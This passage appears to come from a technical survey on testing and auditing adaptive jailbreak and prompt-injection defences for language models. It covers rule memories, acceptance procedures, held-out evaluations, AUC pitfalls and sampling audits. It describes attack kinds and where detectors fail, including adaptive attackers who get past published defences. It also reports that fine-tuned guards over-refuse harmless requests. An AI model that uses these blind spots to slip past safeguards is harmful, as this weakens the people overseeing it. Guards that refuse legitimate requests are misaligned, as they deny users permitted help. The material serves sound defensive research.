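*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for tool-using agents. For each harmful example, the system retrieves the three most similar benign ones, and a language model writes a prohibition and an exemption. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full system refused 89.2% of harmful requests and 9.1% of benign ones. Without the exemptions, it refused 94.3% of harmful requests and 25.0% of benign ones. The exemptions therefore let through about 5 more of every 100 harmful requests but prevented the refusal of about 16 of every 100 benign ones. Liu and colleagues built the memory in advance,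 so the result does not show how refusals change as a memory grows during use.

The SafeHarbor results also suggest that a growing memory needs a good search method. SafeHarbor arranges its rules in a tree, with broad kinds of risk at the top and specific attacks at the bottom. When the researchers replaced the tree with a flat list, the refusal rate rose to 37.3% for benign requests and fell to 48.9% for harmful ones. Irrelevant rules seem to have caused both kinds of error.

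Hu and Hooi claim that refusals do not increase as their memory of rules about attack wrappers grows. This is plausible because the system applies at most two rules to an input, and none if it detects no wrapper, so adding rules should not affect ordinary questions. Harmless requests that use role-play or program code are less protected from mistaken refusal, because they can look wrapped and the system limits the number of rules for each type of wrapper but not the number of types. Hu and Hooi acknowledge that the system sometimes refuses harmless requests, and that it has no way to prune old rules or resolve conflicts between them.

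### Measuring what an update has damaged

Forgetting is a particular risk when an operator retrains a guard model, because the new examples change weights that older decisions also depend on. Yang and colleagues checked AdaptiveGuard for this by testing it on the same 954 plain requests after every update. Its F1 score varied by no more than 0.4 points across the updates and was about 85% after the last one. LlamaGuard-8B, updated in the same way, scored 80%.

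These figures are less reassuring than they look, because 640 of the 954 requests were unsafe. If F1 measures performance on the unsafe requests, a guard that called everything unsafe would score 80%. When Yang and colleagues retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of a small added set, it scored 80.0% or 80.1% after each of the ten attacks and caught every test jailbreak. It may have learned to call nearly everything unsafe, since every new example had that label. Reporting missed attacks and false alarms separately would show whether it did.

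The main experiment also restarted from the same saved model before each attack, so it could not show damage that builds up over ten attacks. In a further test, Yang and colleagues updated a single model on all ten in turn. It detected an average of 100% of test jailbreaks, or 98% when training on each attack stopped early. They conclude that the model retains what it learned from earlier attacks, but their description suggests they tested it only on the attack it had just learned. To measure forgetting, they would have to retest it on the first attack after it had learned the tenth.

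Fine-tuning can also make a guard forget which requests are harmless. Choi and colleagues checked for this in the fine-tuned guard from their live-stream comparison and in a LlamaGuard-3 that they fine-tuned the same way. They used OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful and 200 harmful ones.

| Guard | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful XSTest prompts blocked | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused |
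|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 16.0% | 89.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with Membrane's memory | 9.1% | 89.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 52.5% | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3 alone | 2.8% | 82.0% | 18.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3, fine-tuned | 23.0% | 97.6% | 85.1% |

Both fine-tuned guards blocked more harmful prompts, but they also refused most of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. They seem to have become more likely to refuse prompts in general, rather than better at recognising attacks. The training examples included benign counterparts, so adding harmless examples does not always prevent over-refusal. The results varied widely with the attacks used for training, so fine-tuning does not always do this much damage.

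The comparison covers refusals but not whether a system forgets old attacks. A memory can forget them too. Membrane's planner, for example, can delete or overwrite a cell. The live streams tested only the attack that the system was learning, so they don't show whether it still blocked the other five.

### Testing an entry before it takes effect

An operator can catch many harmful updates with an acceptance procedure:

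1. Put the entry in quarantine, where it cannot block or allow anything.
2. Establish its provenance, meaning who or what produced it and from which example.
3. Compare it with existing entries, and merge it with any that it duplicates.
4. Replay old attacks and benign traffic with and without the entry.
5. Release it to a small share of traffic, then to more if nothing goes wrong.
6. Keep the previous version, and roll back to it if refusals or missed attacks increase.

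In the earlier example, an attack asks for dangerous information in the form of a museum caption. A language model proposes an entry that blocks all requests for museum captions about weapons or poisons. The table shows invented results, with limits the operator set in advance.

| Check | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A person has confirmed the attack | Confirmed |
| Duplicates | No existing entry covers it | None does |
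| 40 variations of the new attack | At least 30 caught | 38 caught, up from 2 |
| 1,000 older attacks | No more than 5 newly missed | None newly missed |
| 20,000 recent benign requests | No more than 20 extra refusals | 12 extra, from 100 to 112 |
| 300 harmless caption requests | No more than 6 extra refusals | 93 extra, from 3 to 96 |

The operator should reject this entry because the last check shows that it blocks almost a third of harmless caption requests. The entry stops the attack and raises overall refusals only from 0.50% to 0.56%, so it would have passed a test on general traffic alone. The operator could try a narrower entry, perhaps one that applies only if the caption must include quantities or instructions, and run the checks again.

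The replay needs many benign requests to detect a small increase in refusals. If none of *n* requests is newly refused, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true increase is about 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out an increase of 0.1 percentage points therefore takes about 3,000 requests with no new refusals.

This testing takes less time for a memory than for a fine-tuned guard, which the operator has to retest on every input. A new Membrane cell needs testing only on the inputs that retrieve it, and a quick search can find those. At 12.9 seconds per prompt, running all 20,000 benign requests one after another would take about three days. If 1% of them retrieved the new cell, the operator could test those 200 in 43 minutes.

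The duplicate check also needs testing. SafeHarbor adds a separate rule when a new example greatly increases the entropy of a group of similar attacks, and otherwise refines an existing rule. Liu and colleagues intend a large increase to indicate a new kind of attack, but their formula appears to produce larger increases for familiar ones. If a group contains four equally typical attacks, adding a fifth typical one raises the entropy by 0.32 bits, while adding an unusual one with a tenth of the others' weight raises it by only 0.12 bits. The check could therefore store near-copies separately and merge new attacks into old entries.

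Since the attack keeps succeeding during these tests, the operator could let a quarantined entry send inputs to a stronger check, but not block or allow them. A false entry would then cause delays instead of refusals. Leng and colleagues' MAAG has short-term and long-term memory, and an operator could use a similar division, keeping quarantined entries in the short-term store and moving them to the long-term store once they pass every test.

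Rolling back an entry must remove it from everything the lookup can return. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of revoked entries in agents' memories, found that agents still took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where no rule in the prompt prohibited it. Where a rule prohibited the action, the figure was 12.9%, but the two groups used different scenarios, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. An operator should also look for entries that the system derived from the bad one. Membrane overwrites a cell when updating it, so the operator can restore the earlier text only from a saved copy.

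## Testing whether the defence catches attacks it has never seen

Replaying old attacks shows whether an update has broken something, but not how the defence will handle an attack nobody has recorded. To estimate that, a tester has to withhold some attacks from the defence and then try them on it. The result depends heavily on how much those attacks differ from the ones the defence has learned or stored.

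### Why a random split does not test novelty

In the most common test, researchers shuffle a collection of labelled prompts, train the filter on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. No test prompt appears in the training data, but almost every one closely resembles prompts that do. For example, a hypothetical collection might contain 1,000 jailbreaks, made by putting 100 harmful requests into each of ten templates. After a random split, each template has about 80 prompts in the training set and 20 in the test set. A filter that had only memorised the first sentence of each template would catch every jailbreak in the test, but it could miss every prompt built on an eleventh template.

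Cross-validation has the same weakness. In the five-fold version, the tester divides the collection into five parts, and each part serves once as the test set while the filter trains on the other four. The result then depends less on how the collection happens to be split, but all ten templates still appear in the training data each time.

As in the tests of T3, a filter can also score well by recognising a prompt's source instead of whether it is harmful, because both sets contain prompts from every source.

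### Stricter tests

The table lists five alternatives, from the least strict to the most.

| Test | What is new to the defence | Why it may still be too easy |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of a known attack | The individual prompts | The same template or generator produced the training prompts |
| Held-out dataset | One collection's sources, style and prompts | Other collections may contain the same kind of attack |
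| Held-out attack family | A whole method of attack | The remaining families may work in much the same way |
| Later attacks | Whatever first appeared after the training data ends | Many later attacks are copies of old ones |
| Adaptive attackers | Attacks that people design against this defence | The testers may have too little time, skill or access |

The first test is only slightly harder than a random split. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) includes an example in its comparison of fifteen released prompt injection detectors. One of them, PIGuard, had trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables and answers about code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's training data. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections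 from both halves and 95.1% of those from the test half alone. On AgentDojo, which hides injections in the results returned by an agent's tools, it caught 2.1%.

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, so a team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have chosen one of the worst for an agent. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside product records from a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine instructions are too few for a precise comparison, but the result gives no sign that training on the instructions helped PIGuard detect them in the records.

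A held-out test set can be a weak test of unseen attacks if it comes from the same source as the training data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes its 200 test prompts as held out, but they came from the same public collection as the jailbreaks in its training data. Sets drawn from one collection can share templates or even whole prompts unless someone removes the overlap.

### Holding out whole datasets

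In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a random train-test split overstates a classifier's performance. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and instructions. The main classifier was a linear probe that reads the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

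Under five-fold cross-validation, the probe's AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.996. This is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Fomin then trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset, treating two similar password datasets as one. The AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912, which means the probe ranked 8.8% of malicious and harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%.

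Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a more direct comparison. The middle column gives the probe's accuracy when its training data included other prompts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the official test set | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
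| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little. Harmless inputs can be unfamiliar too. The probe raised false alarms on 0.8% of the Enron emails when it had trained on similar emails, and on 17.4% when it had not.

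Part of the drop in overall AUC may come from how Fomin pooled the scores. He used a different probe for each held-out dataset, and a score of 0.6 from one probe need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Accuracy on each dataset does not depend on this pooling, and it still fell by more than 16 points on four of the six.

The drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B still caught 98.9% of the dataset's injections, while the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. These differences were hard to predict from cross-validation, where all four models had scored above 0.99.

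### Dataset shortcuts

To test whether the probe could be recognising datasets instead of attacks, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probe reads, and 96.6% of the time using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Of the 17 datasets in the held-out tests, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising any of these eleven is enough to label its prompts correctly.

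Fomin then looked for shortcuts, meaning features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight fell by at least half, or changed sign, when one dataset was left out of training. Fourteen of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts caused the gap. The evidence shows that a classifier could easily exploit a prompt's source, but not how much of the gap comes from doing so.

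Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. They included training the classifier with a penalty on information about the source, giving small datasets more weight, and deleting the identified shortcuts. The average change on held-out datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Fomin did not try every setting, so better-tuned versions might do more.

The remedy with the largest loss was Fomin's removal of the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin's explanation is that the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. This seems plausible for injections in tool results, since their format both marks the dataset and is part of how the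 attack works.

Holding out a dataset doesn't guarantee that its prompts are new. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When one of the two datasets is held out, the copies in the other stay in the training data, so removing them would probably have widened the gap. A tester should search the whole collection for copies before dividing it.

### New families, later attacks and adaptive attackers

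A held-out attack family has to stay out of everything that shapes the defence, including the training data, the stored examples, the data used to choose settings, and any rules someone wrote after seeing the attack. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models for this reason.

Fomin also tried leaving out broad categories of prompt instead of single datasets, and the AUC fell by a further 2.8 points. Accuracy on plain harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%. That category consists of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, so the probe could no longer train on one and be tested on the other.

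A good result on held-out families may only show that the families are alike. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector called AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks across four held-out families. All four try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so AdvGuard could learn that goal from three families and recognise it in the fourth. It also raised no false alarms, but the harmless prompts came from an ordinary random split, so this didn't test AdvGuard on new kinds of harmless prompt.

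Testing a defence on attacks newer than its training data avoids having to decide what counts as an attack family. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 to train a detector on the first month and test it on the next nine. Over those nine months, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

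This decline is much smaller than in many tests with held-out datasets, probably because most of the later attacks were not new. Many came from a website where users voted for jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues sampled each day's attacks in proportion to the votes, so popular old templates kept reappearing with new requests inside them. If 90% of the final attacks used old templates, and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those, it would have had to miss 53% of the new ones to reach 5.5% overall. The real share of old templates could be quite different, which is a good reason to report results for old and new templates separately.

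None of these tests includes an attacker who studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences with attacks that adapted to them. A fixed list of prompts can't replace such an attacker, who bases each new attempt on how the defence handled the last one. The result also depends on the attackers' effort, so the tester should state what they knew, how many attempts they made and how long they had. Liu treats detection rates on fixed attacks as upper bounds, and every rate in this section should be read the same way.

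### How a high AUC can hide a filter that misses almost everything

AUC summarises a filter's performance across every possible threshold, including thresholds that would flag half of all harmless traffic. An operator uses only one threshold, usually chosen to flag 1% of harmless traffic or less. Two filters with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at that setting.

A filter that scores every attack above 94% of harmless prompts but below the other 6% has an AUC of 0.94. If the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the filter catches no attacks. A second filter could score 88% of attacks above every harmless prompt and give the remaining 12% the same distribution of scores as harmless prompts. Its AUC would also be 0.94 (0.88 + 0.12 ÷ 2), but it would catch about 88% of attacks at the same false alarm rate.

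Tehabsim and colleagues found a real case similar to the first filter. On Llama-2, the detector that compares prompts with 1,600 references had an AUC of 0.942 for one family of suffix attacks. With a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, it caught 11.4% of these attacks. With one that flagged 7.6%, it caught all of them. Nearly all the attacks scored within a narrow range just below the first threshold.

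Loosening the threshold would have worked in that case, but it would have raised the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, which means about 22,000 more false alarms on 999,000 harmless inputs. It would have worked only because this attack family scored so close to the threshold, and the operator can't know in advance whether a new family will.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors on four models. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.85 on at least one family of 50 or more prompts but caught less than 20% of that family at a 5% target. At the 1% target, the reference-based detector on Llama-3 caught an average of 17.4% of attacks, although its AUC averaged 0.962 over the same families.

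AUC is still useful because, as with Qwen2.5-7B and ProtectAI-v2 earlier, it shows whether a different threshold could recover missed attacks.

### Auditing traffic that raised no alarm

Tests before release use attacks that somebody has already collected. To find out which attacks get through in real use, the operator has to review a sample of the inputs that raised no alarm. In the earlier example of a million inputs, 989,143 raised no alarm, and 133 of those were attacks.

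If reviewers check *n* random non-matches and find nothing harmful, up to about 3 ÷ *n* of all non-matches could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. If a share *p* of the non-matches is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is the same upper bound as in the replay test for updates. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30.

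If the operator audits 3,000 of the non-matches, the sample will contain 0.4 attacks on average, so the reviewers will find none about two times in three. If they find none, the upper bound on the share of attacks among the non-matches is 0.1%, which still allows nearly 1,000 missed attacks. Attacks also made up 0.1% of the traffic before the filter ran, so the bound can't show that the filter removed any. The reviewers would have to check about 22,300 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 133 missed attacks. At two minutes each, that would take more than 740 hours.

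The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. Medical trials can miss side effects in the same way, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found none to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients took part. If reviewers recognise only 60% of attacks, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to 5 ÷ n, or about 1,650 attacks in this example. An operator can measure that percentage by secretly mixing known attacks into the sample, although reviewers will probably recognise a smaller share of unfamiliar attacks.

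Reviewers can also mark harmless inputs as attacks, so a second person should check every finding.

### Looking first where attacks are more likely

An audit can find far more attacks if it uses a novelty score to choose which inputs to check. If the most unfamiliar 1% of the non-matches, or 9,891 inputs, contains 60 of the 133 attacks, an audit of 3,000 inputs drawn at random from that group should find about 18. The operator could then estimate that the group contains about 59 attacks, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 90. An audit of 3,000 inputs drawn at random from all the non-matches would most likely find none.

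An operator who stopped there would not know about the other 73 attacks. These attacks look familiar, perhaps because they use ordinary language, so sampling unfamiliar inputs will never reveal them. They could also become more common, since attackers repeat what works.

The novelty score may also fail to pick out attacks of any kind. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a similar problem in checking whether a contractor trained a model as agreed. In its simulations, when violations left no trace in the measurements of training steps, auditors who concentrated on steps with unusual measurements needed more checks than those who chose steps uniformly at random.

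The operator should therefore sample both groups, for example by taking 2,000 inputs from the unfamiliar group and 1,000 from the rest. At the rates above, the second sample would almost never contain one of the 73 attacks, but its purpose is to catch a much larger failure. If an ordinary-looking attack grew to 0.5% of the familiar traffic, nearly 5,000 inputs, the chance of missing it completely would be less than 1%.

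The results for the two samples should stay separate. Each attack found in the first represents about 5 in the traffic, while each one found in the second represents about 979, so a single attack found by chance in the second would dominate a combined estimate.

Small groups of users need their own samples for the same reason. If 0.5% of messages are in Swahili, a random audit of 3,000 messages includes about 15 of them, and finding no attacks in those 15 leaves an upper bound of about 18% on the attack rate among Swahili messages. *ProxyGuard* (2026) shows the general problem with a group that makes up 2% of a population. Finding 500 members by random sampling may require screening about 25,000 records.

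Audits also have to continue when nothing seems wrong. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a monitor that watches for changes in a safety classifier's errors and requests labels only after an alarm. In tests that introduced several new kinds of harm one after another, two never set off the alarm. They point out that without an alarm there is no audit and there are no labels, so nobody can confirm that the traffic was harmless.

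### What a test report should state

A report should give the detection rate for each attack family separately, along with the number of prompts in that family. One of the families that Tehabsim and colleagues used has only 19 prompts, so each prompt changes its rate by about 5 percentage points. If a detector depends on a random selection of stored examples, the report should also give results for several selections. On Mistral, changing only the stored reference prompts moved the detection rate for suffix attacks between 0% and 100%. Among about 50 selections, the published ones had the highest average AUC on three of the four models and the second highest on the fourth, so anyone using a different selection should expect worse results.

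The report should give a false positive rate that the tester measured at the same threshold as the detection rates and on traffic like the operator's own. For agents, it should also give the share of tasks that false alarms would stop. Liu found that PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, including a message confirming a password change. Because a task usually involves several results, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of tasks.

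Tests should separately measure how often the defence flags harmless inputs of unfamiliar kinds. An older detector, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the tool results in a simulated customer service system. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. If the attacks in a test are in code or in a rare language, the test should include harmless inputs in the same form.

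For a defence that learns, the report should state how long a new attack continues before anybody notices it, preferably as a number of attacks. Sandoval and Topcu measured this by slowly adding a new category of harm to a simulated stream until it made up 30% of the traffic. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the traffic. Based on the test's schedule, about 420 items in that category had arrived by then. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 streams with nothing new. Where attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, as in the earlier example, a monitor this insensitive might never notice them.

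Results before and after an update should cover old attacks as well as the new one. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, which raised detection from 95.8% to 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they retrained only the model's last layer in the same way, detection fell by about one percentage point. Better detection of one attack can also hide worse detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added suffix attacks to their detector's references on Llama-3, as described earlier, its average for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut that average from 47.2% to 9.5%, and the detector also caught fewer suffix attacks. Results should also count the attacks that succeed while the defence is learning, which Membrane's live-stream results left out.

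The report should name who or what judged the outcomes and define success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that automated judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer, and *JailMeter* (2026) reports substantial differences among eight judging methods.

A judge accurate enough for a benchmark may make too many errors for an audit. The language model that Sandoval and Topcu used as a judge agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items, which is good enough to compare two classifiers when harmful items are common. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless inputs, the random audit of 3,000 non-matches would produce about 30 false findings and, more often than not, no real ones.
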